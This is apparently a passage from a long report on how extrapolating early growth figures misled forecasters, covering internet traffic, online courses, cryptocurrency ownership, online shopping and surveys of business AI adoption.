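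The later readings are less certain than the early ones. Until 1994 the US government paid for the main backbone, and its traffic was measured carefully. After that, private carriers did not publish their figures, so Coffman and Odlyzko relied on indirect evidence. They added up traffic at the public exchange points where networks met, which carried about 500 terabytes a month in mid-1996 and 1,200 in December 1997. They also estimated what home users could generate. About 20 million accounts, each connected for 25 hours a month at about 5,000 bits per second, produced roughly 1,000 terabytes a month, and they guessed that offices would at least double this. These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but a doubling every hundred days from the end of 1996 would have produced about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the top of their range.

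Odlyzko also checked the claim with simple arithmetic. If traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, it would have grown about 17 million times. Spread over 500 million users, that would have been about 1.5 million bits per second for each person, day and night. Most users had modems that could send at most 28,000 bits per second and were online for less than an hour a day.

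People may also have confused traffic with the capacity of the links that carried it. In early 1998, John Sidgmore of the telecommunications company WorldCom said that the capacity of its internet links was growing tenfold a year, while its internet revenues were only doubling. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic. Odlyzko found that traffic on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States grew by 88% a year between 1996 and 2001, while capacity grew by 165%. When the British academic network doubled its transatlantic capacity in 1998, its managers announced that users were quickly filling it, but Coffman and Odlyzko found from the daily figures that traffic had risen by less than a third.

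Extrapolating early growth would also have been a mistake for modems. The number of modems in the United States grew by about 60% a year between 1965 and 1970, to more than 150,000. If that rate had continued, there would have been about 200 billion by 2000. Forecasters in 1970 expected growth to slow to 25–30% a year, and Coffman and Odlyzko found that it did.

Investors who believed the faster figure expected demand to outrun supply and put money into optical networks. Coffman and Odlyzko attribute the telecommunications crash of 2000 to the discovery that capacity, built and planned, greatly exceeded traffic. Odlyzko thinks the doubling claim also helped to inflate technology shares more broadly. Neither paper measures how much of the investment came from this belief, but Crowe used the claim to argue to analysts that demand for his company's product would grow faster than supply.

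The scores for the internet depend on which series a forecaster used.

| Series | Ceiling | Timing | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Logistic curves gave 39 million and 101 million, and the count passed both within two years of the last reading used | Constant growth from 1981–1985 ran almost three years late, and from 1990–1994 it was nearly exact for 1999 | Right |
| Users | A logistic curve gave 66% for the United States, against probably more than 84% | Modis expected growth outside the United States and Europe to wait about two decades, and much of it came within nine years | Right |
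| Traffic | Constant growth has none | For 2000, growth from 1990–1994 was at least 19 times too low and growth from 1994–1996 at least 360 times too high | Right |

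## What did early figures predict for online courses and cryptocurrency?

Like electricity and the internet, massive open online courses and cryptocurrency grew many times over in their first years. Forecasters expected the courses to put universities out of business and cryptocurrency to follow the internet's path. Both now have far more sign-ups than when the forecasters wrote, but the predicted effects haven't arrived on time.

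### Online courses and the fate of universities

A massive open online course, or MOOC, is a university-style course that anyone can join online. MOOCs were free at first. In late 2011, more than 300,000 people joined three such courses from Stanford. One of those learners, Dhawal Shah, founded Class Central, a search engine for online courses that has published yearly counts of learners. The figures below come from Shah's *MOOCs in 2013* (2013) and Class Central's later reviews, up to *A Decade of MOOCs* (2021).

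| Year | People who had ever registered (millions) | New that year (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2012 | 2 | about 2 |
| 2013 | 10 | about 8 |
| 2014 | 16–18 | about 7 |
| 2015 | 35 | about 18 |
| 2016 | 58 | 23 |
| 2017 | 81 | 23 |
| 2018 | 101 | 20 |
| 2019 | 120 | about 20 |
| 2020 | 180 | 60 |
| 2021 | 220 | 40 |

The totals add up the numbers course providers report, so someone who registered with two providers probably counts twice. The series also has a break because Class Central's *By The Numbers* (2019) dropped China, whose largest provider had 14 million learners a year earlier, and added India's Swayam platform, which had 10 million.

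Most of the famous predictions date from 2012 and 2013, when the total was between 2 and 10 million:

- Sebastian Thrun, who co-founded the course company Udacity, told Wired in March 2012 that in fifty years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education.
- Daphne Koller, a co-founder of its rival Coursera, said in 2012 that a "tsunami" was coming, which universities could either surf or let crush them.
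- The education writer Michael Horn said in 2012 that students would be able to combine online courses into degrees costing one or two thousand dollars.
- Nathan Harden, in *The End of the University as We Know It* (December 2012), predicted that half of America's roughly 4,500 colleges would disappear within fifty years.
- Clayton Christensen, a Harvard business professor, and Horn wrote in the New York Times in November 2013 that the bottom quarter of colleges in every tier would close or merge within 10 to 15 years.

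Class Central's *The Second Year of The MOOC* (2020) reviewed the 2012 claims, including Koller's and Horn's, and found that most had not come true. Horn's came closest. Georgia Tech's online master's degree in computer science, which began with Udacity, had over 9,000 students in 2019, though it cost several times what Horn had suggested. The number of American colleges has also fallen since 2013, but mostly because for-profit colleges closed after enrolment dropped and federal rules tightened.

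These forecasters saw courses with 100,000 registrations and inferred that students would leave universities, without calculating a number from the sign-up series. Their inference depended on people finishing courses, coming back for more and treating the courses as a substitute for a degree, none of which registration counts measure.

### What people did after signing up

Justin Reich and José Ruipérez-Valiente of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had better data for *The MOOC Pivot*, published in Science in 2019. They studied courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX, the platform the two universities founded. The data covered 12.6 million registrations between 2012 and 2018, according to the Quebec science news site Pieuvre.

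The vast majority of learners never returned after their first year. About 3% of participants finished their course in 2017–18, down from nearly 6% in 2014–15. Among those who paid for a certificate, 46% finished. The education technology blog e-Literate noted that the number of new learners peaked in 2016. More than 80% of learners came from countries that the United Nations rates high or very high on human development, according to Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* (2019). Thrun had said the aim was to bring education to places it could not reach at the time.

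Completion rates can be an unfair measure, because many people sign up only to look around. Reich had earlier surveyed nearly 80,000 people in nine Harvard courses to test this, and The Cite (2014) summarized the results. Of those who said they intended to finish, 19.5% did, compared with 5.4% of those with no such intention. Intentions therefore explain part of the low rate, but about four out of five people who meant to finish did not. People who answer a survey are probably more motivated than those who ignore it, so 19.5% is likely an overestimate.

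Measures of how widely a university's online courses are used can differ greatly. By early 2021, the University of Copenhagen's 20 courses had attracted 702,108 different learners, who had completed courses 87,502 times and paid for 10,467 enrolments (University of Copenhagen, 2021).

Katy Jordan of the Open University collected public enrolment figures in 2014 and found that the average online course enrolled about 43,000 students, of whom 6.5%, or about 2,800, finished. Enrolment per course was already falling, but total enrolment kept growing because providers kept adding courses. A forecaster who looked only at the total would have missed the decline.

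Sign-ups for this kind of course more than tripled between 2013 and 2015, so a later article in e-Literate goes too far in claiming that everybody knew such courses had failed within a year of their peak hype. The claim is a fairer description of what was known about completion.

### The pandemic and afterwards

Before 2020, the providers gained about the same number of learners each year. Then universities closed their campuses, and in April 2020 Coursera, edX and FutureLearn attracted as many new users as in all of 2019. Coursera gained 31 million learners in 2020, up from 8 million in 2019, and another 21 million in 2021.

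The slowdown that followed is barely visible in the cumulative count. Someone who expected another 60 million learners in 2021 would have forecast a total of 240 million, only 9% above the actual 220 million, but would have overestimated new sign-ups by 50%.

By then the companies had changed their product. Class Central's *Monetization over Massiveness* (2016) described certificates and graded assignments moving behind paywalls, and discussion forums where hardly anyone posted. Providers were now aiming at professionals who would pay for credentials. Their combined revenue grew from nothing in 2012 to well over half a billion dollars in 2021. That year Coursera raised $519 million in its stock market listing, and the education company 2U bought edX for $800 million.

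2U filed for bankruptcy in July 2024. Coursera reported about 168 million registered learners at the end of that year, and in December 2025 it agreed to merge with Udemy, another large course company. The surviving business sells professional training, and universities are among its suppliers. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente had reached a similar conclusion in a passage that Picciano quotes, writing that new education technologies usually end up "domesticated by existing cultures and systems". They offered the story as a caution about the next innovation, which they suggested might be artificial intelligence.

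### A billion cryptocurrency owners by the end of 2022

A cryptocurrency is a digital asset, such as bitcoin, that people can hold as an investment or use for payments without a bank. Crypto.com, an exchange where people buy and sell these assets, estimates the number of owners worldwide. Its January 2022 report, *Crypto Market Sizing* (Hon, Wang, Bolger and colleagues, 2022), put the number at 106 million in January 2021, 221 million in June and 295 million in December. The report projected 1 billion owners by the end of 2022 if a similar rate of increase continued.

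The number of owners grew 2.8-fold during 2021, and another year at that rate would give 821 million, not the forecast billion. The table compares the published forecast with other ways of extending the same three figures. The later count of 425 million comes from the company's *Crypto Market Sizing Report 2022*.

| Way of extending the 2021 readings | Owners at end of 2022 | Forecast divided by later count |
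|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 1 billion | 2.4 |
| Same percentage growth as in all of 2021 | 821 million | 1.9 |
| Same percentage growth as from June to December 2021 | 526 million | 1.2 |
| Same gain in owners as in 2021 | 484 million | 1.1 |

The number of cryptocurrency owners more than doubled in the first half of 2021 but grew by only a third in the second half. Hon and colleagues compared the second half of 2021 with the second half of 2020, found slightly faster growth and called it accelerating adoption. Yet the web page that accompanied the report, *Crypto Market Sizing Report 2021 and 2022 Forecast* (2022), said that "traction slowed" in the second half. A forecast based on the latest six months would have been off by about a quarter.

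Other forecasters also predicted a billion users, but for a different date. BTW Media's *Crypto to reach billion users next year, Raoul Pal predicts* (2024) reported that Pal, who runs the financial media company Real Vision, expected more than a billion users in 2025. Crypto.com counted 741 million that year, according to its *Crypto Market Sizing 2025*.

### Why a company's count and a household survey disagree

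The US Federal Reserve asks a sample of American adults each October whether they used cryptocurrency in the past year, as an investment or for payments. The table compares the answers in the Federal Reserve's *Economic Well-Being of U.S. Households in 2025* (2026) with Crypto.com's counts. The company's figure for 2023 comes from The Block's *Global crypto owners increased 34% to 580 million by end of 2023* (2024).

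| Year | Owners worldwide, December (Crypto.com) | US adults who held or used any (Federal Reserve) | US adults who bought something or paid with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 295 million | 12% | 2% |
| 2022 | 425 million | 10% | 2% |
| 2023 | 580 million | 7% | 1% |
| 2024 | 659 million | 8% | 2% |
| 2025 | 741 million | 10% | 2% |

The worldwide count grew two and a half times over, while the American share fell by almost half and then recovered most of the loss. Part of the gap may be real, since ownership could have grown faster outside the United States. But K33 Research's *Norwegian Crypto Survey 2023* (2023) also found a fall, to 345,000 owners, or 8% of adults, 75,000 fewer than in 2022. Crypto.com's count rose by 39% during 2022.

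The rest of the gap probably comes from how the company counts. For December 2021, Hon and colleagues started with about 28 million bitcoin addresses at 24 exchanges. These addresses reveal only people who move bitcoin between exchanges, which the team put at 17.5% of users. They divided by that share, and by the exchanges' 92% share of the market, to get 176 million bitcoin owners. The same steps gave 23 million owners of ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency. They then adjusted for people who owned both, people who owned neither and people who didn't use exchanges, and arrived at 295 million owners, about nine for each address they found.

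Small changes in the assumptions therefore change the total substantially. If 20% of users moved bitcoin between exchanges instead of 17.5%, the total would be 262 million instead of 295 million. The assumptions also contradict each other. By the team's count, 176 million of the 295 million owners, or 60%, held bitcoin, so at most 40% could have held neither bitcoin nor ether, but the final step assumes that 47% did.

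Hon and colleagues also acknowledge that all of their assumed shares rely at least partly on Crypto.com's own customers, who may not resemble other owners. They note that the method assumes everyone who has ever left a trace still owns cryptocurrency, although some have probably sold.

The *2024 Global State of Crypto Report* (2024) from Gemini, a cryptocurrency exchange, found that the number of past owners had risen slightly in each of several countries, which suggests that some people sold during the 2022 price crash. More than 70% of past owners said they might return to cryptocurrency.

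Surveys also disagree. Gemini put American ownership at 21% in 2024, while the Federal Reserve's figure was 8%. The Pew Research Center found that 17% of Americans had ever invested in, traded or used cryptocurrency, which includes people who sold years ago. The Federal Reserve warns that its figure may be too high, because people who answer online surveys may be more comfortable with technology than average. But its survey has tracked the same kind of use every year since 2021.

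The Federal Reserve report also counts people who pay with cryptocurrency separately from those who hold it. Only 2% of adults used it to buy something or make a payment in 2025. The report cites a separate survey in which 0.3% of adults had paid with cryptocurrency in the past month, compared with 83% who had paid with cash.

### Cryptocurrency on the internet's curve

In February 2022 the bank Wells Fargo told investors that cryptocurrency was close to a "hyper-adoption phase" like the internet's in the mid-to-late 1990s, according to the news site Blockworks. The bank's chart compared internet users from 1993 onwards with cryptocurrency users from 2014 onwards. Internet users rose from 77 million in 1996 to 412 million in 2000, and the bank suggested that cryptocurrency could soon grow in the same way.

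The number of internet users multiplied by 5.4 between 1996 and 2000. Crypto.com counted 295 million cryptocurrency owners at the end of 2021, and if that number had grown as fast, it would have reached about 1.6 billion by the end of 2025. The company counted 741 million, so the projection was too high by a factor of 2.1, even though the count probably includes many people who have sold.

Among Americans, internet use rose from 9% in 1995 to 22% in 1997, while cryptocurrency use fell from 12% in 2021 to 7% in 2023.

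The bank's chart matched the internet in 1993 with cryptocurrency in 2014. By that match, cryptocurrency in 2021 corresponds to the internet in 2000, when the internet's late-1990s surge was already over. Cryptocurrency had 295 million users, against 412 million for the internet at the same age. The bank could place cryptocurrency just before a take-off only by matching it to an earlier stage of the internet.

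Three years later, Wells Fargo's *Intro to digital assets* (2025) again described cryptocurrency use as perhaps "a little ahead of the mid-1990s internet" and said an inflection point might be near. According to the chart's notes, the internet figures cover people who went online in the previous twelve months, while the cryptocurrency figure covers people who "have used" digital assets. This difference makes cryptocurrency use look higher relative to internet use, because the cryptocurrency figure can include people who had not used digital assets in the past year.

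Pal's forecast used a similar model. The Informer Post's *Perfect Chart Shows 4,000,000,000 People Adopting Bitcoin and Crypto* reports that Pal compared cryptocurrency's growth of 137% a year with the internet's, which was 76% a year and slowed to 43% after its eighth year. At 43% a year, the 516 million users that Pal cited would pass a billion in two years. Crypto.com's count grew by only 13% a year between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Using the internet's rate allowed for a slowdown, but cryptocurrency's growth slowed much more.

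### The jump in online shopping in 2020

Online shopping was established by 2020 and had two decades of official figures, but the newest figures were the misleading ones. The Census Bureau estimated that online sales made up about 8% of US retail sales in spring 2016 and just under 11% in spring 2019. The share jumped to about 16% when shops closed in spring 2020.

Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, hired heavily because it expected the shift to online shopping to be permanent. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company had wrongly bet that online shopping would leap ahead by five or even ten years. Shopify cut about 10% of its workforce. By then the online share had slipped to between 14% and 15%.

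The share climbed back to about 16% by the spring of 2025. A forecast that ignored the pandemic and extended the 2016 to 2019 growth of roughly 0.9 percentage points a year would have been almost exactly right. The temporary shock made the most recent data a worse basis for forecasting than the older data.

### Scores on the simple test

The table shows the same two projections as in the earlier cases. The cryptocurrency series began too recently for a five-year forecast, so their forecasts cover shorter periods.

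| Series | Readings used | Date forecast | Constant gain | Constant growth | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online course learners, worldwide | 2011–2015 | 2020 | 78 million | 13.4 billion | 180 million |
| Cryptocurrency owners, worldwide (Crypto.com) | January–December 2021 | End of 2025 | 1.05 billion | 17.7 billion | 741 million |
| US adults using cryptocurrency (Federal Reserve) | 2021–2023 | 2025 | 2% | 4% | 10% |
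| Online share of US retail sales | Spring 2016–2020 | Spring 2025 | 26% | 38% | 16% |

Six of the eight projections fail the test, which allows an error of up to a factor of two as long as the direction is right. The constant-gain projections for Crypto.com's count and for online shopping pass, although they were too high by factors of 1.4 and 1.6. All four constant-growth projections fail, and two exceed the world's population.

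The constant-gain projection for online courses was too low by a factor of 2.3, and it failed only because of the pandemic. If the providers had kept gaining about 20 million learners a year, the 2020 total would have been about 140 million and the projection would have passed. In the Federal Reserve's series, cryptocurrency use had declined for two years, so both methods forecast a further fall, but use rose.

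These four series can't show how often early figures mislead in general, since people remember them partly because they disappointed someone, but they do include forecasts that people published and acted on. Crypto.com's forecast was too high by a factor of 2.4 after one year, and Wells Fargo's comparison was too high by a factor of 2.1 after four years. Pal's forecast was too high by a factor of at least 1.35, so it would pass the test even though the total never reached a billion. The predictions about universities have been wrong so far, and the sign-up series kept rising, so it would have given no warning.

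The forecasters can reply that the technologies are still growing. American cryptocurrency use has risen for two years, online shopping is back at its pandemic peak, and Coursera has more than twice as many registered learners as in 2020. If Crypto.com's count keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 12.4%, itself a naive extrapolation, it will pass a billion around mid-2028. Christensen and Horn's forecast for colleges runs until 2028, and Thrun's and Harden's run until 2062.

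The reply is a good reason to limit each verdict to the date the forecaster chose, but it doesn't justify decisions that depended on that date. Shopify had hired for the level of online shopping it expected in 2022, and a later recovery did not help the staff it had already laid off.

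## What do the AI adoption figures show, and how have early readings of them fared?

Nobody can yet check a long-range forecast of AI adoption, because the main American series began only in September 2023. But some conclusions drawn from its early figures can already be checked against later data. Several announcements that growth had stalled were out of date within months. The projected time for AI use to even out across US states roughly doubled after one more reading. Businesses forecast their own use six months ahead fairly well.

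### The Census Bureau's survey

The Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers US businesses that have employees. Each year the Census Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million of them and splits it into six panels of about 200,000. A different panel receives the questionnaire every two weeks, so each business receives it every 12 weeks. In late 2025 about 20,000 businesses, or one in ten of those asked, answered each time, according to Allen. With that many answers, sampling error on a share near 18% is only about half a percentage point either way, though businesses that don't reply may differ from those that do.

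The original question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services". Allen says the Bureau chose this narrow wording to capture significant use. A second question covers expected use over the next six months.

Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, argued in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (January 2026) that the question's narrow wording left room for confusion. A software company might not think of itself as producing goods, and a firm that used AI only in finance or customer service could truthfully answer no. The Bureau had changed the question in November 2025 to cover AI "in any of its business functions".

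The table shows selected national readings. Those from November 2025 onwards come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that lists every reading since the change.

| Period | Wording | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2024 | Producing goods or services | about 6% |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10% |
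| Two weeks to November 16, 2025 | Any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to April 19, 2026 | Any business function | 19.8% |
| Two weeks to October 4, 2026 | Any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to November 1, 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0% |

Joining the first two wordings into one series would make AI use appear to have risen by about three-quarters in six weeks. Multiplying the old figures by a fixed number wouldn't correct this, because the size of the jump differed by industry. Allen's figures imply that when the wording changed, the share rose from about 23% to 33% in professional services, a factor of 1.5, but from about 5% to 12% in manufacturing, a factor of 2.6. Some of each jump may also be real growth between the last old reading and the first new ones.

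It is therefore hard to say whether adoption has sped up, since the two questions count different things and their growth rates can't be soundly compared. Under the second wording, the share rose by 7.3 points in 46 weeks, or about 8 points a year, compared with 3.9 points in the last year of the old wording. But percentage growth fell from 68% to about 49% a year. Growth in points and percentage growth often move in opposite directions early on an S-curve.

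Even when the question's wording stayed the same, a few months of readings gave unstable forecasts. The share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 18.9% in late January 2026. Extending that gain would have given 24.7% for early October, almost exactly the actual 24.6%. But the next reading, two weeks after the January one, was 17.5%, and extending the trend from November to that reading would have given 18.1% for early October.

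That spring, the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that AI use had hovered between 17% and 20% since December and found no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees. This was accurate for those months but a poor guide to the next ones. The national share rose 2.5 points in the 22 weeks to April 19 and 4.8 points in the 24 weeks after that.

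### The chart of falling use at large firms

In September 2025, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, published a post, *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, that charted the Census figures by firm size. The chart used an average of the latest six surveys, which includes each of the six panels once. Among firms with more than 250 employees, the share using AI had peaked at about 14% and then fallen to about 12%. Sløk concluded that the data were starting to show a slowdown among large companies.

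Fortune (2025) covered the chart in a story about whether the AI bubble was about to burst, but warned that the fall might be a blip. It noted that the share answering yes to the question about expected use had levelled off but had not fallen in the same way. A second Fortune (2025) story the next day described the fall as a reversal after a steep climb. It mistakenly gave 3.7%, the figure for all firms, as the starting point for large firms in September 2023.

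The decline may have been real, but it was small compared with the uncertainty in the data. Allen reports that firms with 250 or more employees supplied about 2.2% of responses in late 2025, or roughly 440 in each survey. If the proportion was similar that summer, each six-survey average covered about 2,600 responses from large firms, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. The drop was between 1.5 and 2 points, depending on which account of the peak is right. Measuring from the highest reading also exaggerates a fall, because chance has often pushed that reading up.

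It also concerned few firms, since businesses with 250 or more employees make up only 0.9% of US firms, although they employ 56% of workers. A two-point drop among them would lower the national share by only about 0.02 points. The national share was still rising when the old series ended. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, fitted a trend with one bend to the old series and found that growth had sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg calls that date exploratory because the method picked whichever date fitted best. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from then would have missed about 3.5 points of growth by October 2025.

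The last reading under the old wording covered the period to October 5, 2025, when the average for large firms was about 12% to 13%, close to Apollo's last figure. A government shutdown then interrupted the survey, which resumed with a different question. The old series therefore ended too soon to show whether the dip would last.

The software developer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reran Apollo's chart a year later with the new data. Under the second wording, use among companies in the same size group rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Anyone who took the original chart as the start of a lasting decline in large companies' AI use was wrong. Extending the fall between July and August 2025 would have taken these companies' use to zero within a year.

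The newer figures measure something broader, so they can't show that the 2025 dip was false. Use under the old definition could even have stayed at 12% of large firms. Those firms would have made up 40% of the large firms using AI for anything in February and about 30% by October, which could happen if most new adopters used AI only for office work. It is more likely that both kinds of use grew, but nobody has asked the old question since October 2025.

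### "Super Intelligence" replaces "Artificial Intelligence"

The Bureau changed the wording again for the survey it began on October 19, 2026. To comply with Executive Order 14434, the question now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI", with the old name in brackets. The examples also changed and now include virtual SI agents for customer service.

A respondent might take "Super Intelligence" to mean something more advanced than a chatbot and answer no. The first two readings under the new name show little sign of this. The national share was 24.6% in the last survey under the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0%. The small initial drop probably reflects which panel was answering. In Kent Applied's list, readings 12 and 24 weeks apart come from the same panel, unless the Bureau replaced the sample in between. The panel that first saw the new name had also given a lower reading than the preceding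 panel in February and May, when the wording was unchanged.

Comparing each reading with the one 12 weeks earlier removes most of this difference between panels. The 12-week gains were 2.6, 3.2, 2.1 and 3.1 points in the last four surveys before the change, and 2.4 and 2.6 points in the first two after it. The new name therefore seems to have had little effect on the national figure, although two readings can't rule out an effect of about half a point.

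Readings for individual industries are noisier. The share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI fell from 27.6% to 24.6% when the name changed, but it had also fallen by 3 points between late January and early February, when the wording stayed the same. A forecaster following one industry could easily mistake an ordinary swing for a response to the new name.

### Why other surveys give much higher figures

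Other measures put American AI use in late 2025 at more than double the Census figure, or even four times as high. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports one of them, from a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, run with the countries' central banks between November 2025 and January 2026. It found that 69% of firms used AI. The rate was highest in the United States, at 78%, and lowest in Australia, at 59%, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*.

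The Real-Time Population Survey has asked 5,000 to 6,000 Americans about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. The Ramp index uses payments rather than survey answers to measure the share of Ramp's business customers that pay for AI products in a given month.

| Measure, late 2025 | Who or what it covers | What counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | US firms, each counted equally | AI in any business function | Past two weeks | 18% |
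| Census survey, weighted by employment | The same firms, counted by number of workers | AI in any business function | Past two weeks | 32% |
| Executive survey, US | Firms, counted by number of workers | Large language models only | Current use | 54% |
| Executive survey, US | Firms, counted by number of workers | Any of seven kinds of AI technology | Current use | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | US workers | Generative AI for their job | No fixed period | 41% |
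| Ramp's index | Businesses that use Ramp | Paying for an AI product | One month | 45% |

Allen thinks the largest source of variation is probably which firms the surveys cover and how they weight them. About 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees, and the Census survey counts every firm equally. Only 38% of the American executives in the other survey worked at firms that small, and its headline figure gives more weight to firms with more workers. Larger firms use AI more, so both differences raise the executive survey's figure.

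In a Census Bureau paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), weighting the Census answers by employment raises the share from 18% to 32%. That closes only 14 of the 60 points between 18% and 78%, so firm size can't be the main reason for the gap.

The range of technologies that executives could count as AI explains more of the gap. Their questionnaire listed seven, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing. Counting only large language models lowers the American figure to 54%, which is still 22 points above the Census figure, even though the Census question covers more than language models. Its examples include machine learning and voice recognition.

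The rest of the difference between the surveys probably comes from how they ask about AI and who answers. A list of seven technologies may remind an executive of uses that a single yes-or-no question would not. The Census question also covers only the past two weeks. About 10% to 11% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI, but counting all of them as users would raise the unweighted figure only to about 29%. Allen suggests that senior leaders may also feel pressure to report using AI, which would raise the share who say they do.

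The executive survey also shows that a high adoption rate can coincide with light use. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI themselves in a typical week, but average use was 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment so far.

The worker survey gives 41% mainly because it counts people, and many people work at large firms. It asks whether people use generative AI for their job, without a two-week limit. The missing limit matters less, because about 35% had used it at work in the past week. Some 12% had used it every day that week.

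In the household survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI at work, but only 32% of workers were at firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. The second share should be higher, because not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it. Some employees probably use tools that their firm's respondent doesn't know about or doesn't count. The household survey can also reach people, such as government employees, whom a survey of businesses leaves out.

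Surveys of the whole population count personal use too. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, put generative AI adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years of its mass-market launch. That is nearly three times the share of firms using AI in the Census survey, but many of those people may use it only for minor personal tasks.

### What payments show

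Ramp presents its index as more reliable than surveys because it records actual spending. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) charts the index's 50.4% for March 2026 beside a government estimate of 18.9%.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's index misses employees who use free tools or the AI features inside other software. These omissions should make Ramp's figure lower than the Census figure, so other differences must explain why it is higher. The most likely one is that Ramp's customers are not a random sample. Businesses that choose a financial technology company to manage their spending may be more willing than average to buy software. Ramp's window is also longer, and a business that pays for a subscription counts as an adopter even if nobody used it that month.

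Another payment-based measure gives a far lower figure than Ramp's. JPMorganChase found that 6.5% of small businesses that started in 2025 paid for an AI tool in their first month, up from 4.1% of those that started in 2024 and 1.6% in 2023. The two figures don't contradict each other, because new small firms have had little time to buy anything. But they show that even payment-based estimates of AI adoption depend on which businesses are covered and for how long.

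Payments show depth of use better than a yes-or-no survey. The adoption rate counts each paying business once, however much it spends. In Ramp's summer report, according to the news site TechInformed, the median business that paid for AI spent $12 per employee a month, while the median among the top 1% spent $7,401.

Ramp's monthly figures also show how quickly people drew opposite conclusions from the same series.

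| Month covered | Share paying for AI | What the report or headline concluded |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 41% | Adoption may be levelling off |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | Adoption is re-accelerating |
| November 2025 | 45% | Adoption has flatlined |
| March 2026 | 50.4% | Adoption has passed the halfway point |
| July 2026 | 56% | |

A news story, *Corporate AI adoption may be leveling off, according to Ramp data* (2025), reported a pause after almost ten months of growth. Ramp itself then published two conclusions, three weeks apart. *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) was based on a rise of 0.9 points in one month, and *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) was based on one month without a rise.

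The December post did not say that a bubble was popping, but argued that another run-up in adoption would need a step change in the technology or something comparable. Adoption then rose by more than five percentage points in four months, and by a similar amount in the next four. The post doesn't establish whether better models caused these gains. Treating the flat month as the ceiling would have put the ceiling at 45%, which adoption passed within four months.

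One simple projection from these posts would have worked well. In October 2025, 35.8% of Ramp's businesses paid OpenAI, up 0.3 points that month, and 14.3% paid Anthropic, up 2.1 points. At those rates, Anthropic would have overtaken OpenAI in October 2026. By the time of the St. Louis Fed's post that month, more businesses in the index paid Anthropic than any other provider. The projection's success would have been partly luck, because neither company grew steadily. OpenAI's share levelled off and Anthropic's growth sped up sharply in early 2026.

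Ramp has since changed its method, so the spring and summer figures may not be exactly comparable. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explained that the index would now focus on spending per employee because the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Ramp's own payment data don't support that claim. The share of businesses paying for AI rose by 15 points in the 14 months to July 2026, and at that pace it would take more than three more years to reach 100%. More businesses may use AI than pay for it, since some tools are free, but Ramp's index doesn't measure free use.

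### When will AI use even out across US states?

Anthropic projected in January 2026, in one of its regular reports on how people use its Claude models, that Claude use per person would be about equal across US states in two to five years (Anthropic, 2026). It noted that economically important technologies of the twentieth century had taken around half a century to spread fully across the country.

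The projection starts from an index for each state, which is the state's share of Claude use divided by its share of the working-age population. A state with an index of 2 uses Claude twice as much as its population would suggest, and when use is equal everywhere every index is 1. Anthropic assumed that each index moves towards 1 by a constant proportion every three months:

index now = (index three months ago)^β

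The states converge faster when β is smaller. With a β of 0.77, a state starting at 2 would be at 1.7 after three months and 1.07 after a little over two years. With a β of 0.99, which Anthropic used to represent twentieth-century technologies, the same state would still be above 1.4 after 15 years.

Anthropic estimated β by comparing August 2025 with November 2025, and the simplest method gave 0.77. But random errors in the readings can make states appear to converge when they aren't. If a state's August index was too high by chance, its November index will probably be lower, which looks like movement towards 1. To reduce this error, Anthropic used each state's mix of occupations to predict its August index and estimated β from the predictions. That gave about 0.86 to 0.89, at which rate most of the gap would close in four to five years. Anthropic warned that these estimates rested on three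 months of data and that diffusion might prove slower.

In March, Anthropic (2026) added a reading from February and changed its projection of how long Claude use would take to even out across the states to five to nine years. The states were still converging, but more slowly. That one additional reading doubled the middle of the range, from three and a half years to seven. The new range can't be checked until the 2030s, but the revision already shows how little the first estimate could be trusted as a date. Both ranges are still much shorter than half a century, so the claim that Claude is spreading unusually fast within the country has held up better than the first estimate.

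The same reports contain a second early trend that reversed. Anthropic classifies conversations as automation, in which users hand over a task, or augmentation, in which they work through it with Claude. Automation rose from 41% of conversations in January 2025 to 49% in August, when it overtook augmentation. Extending that rise would have given about 52% for November, but the actual share was 45%. Anthropic concluded that the underlying trend was still towards automation and that the August figure had overstated its speed. Anthropic had also switched to a newer model for classifying the conversations, which can change the results slightly.

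### Businesses' forecasts of their own use

In the Census survey, businesses report whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Their answers are a large set of short-range forecasts that don't depend on extending a curve. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares these forecasts with actual use six months later. The forecasts were too high at first, then too low, and recently close to actual use.

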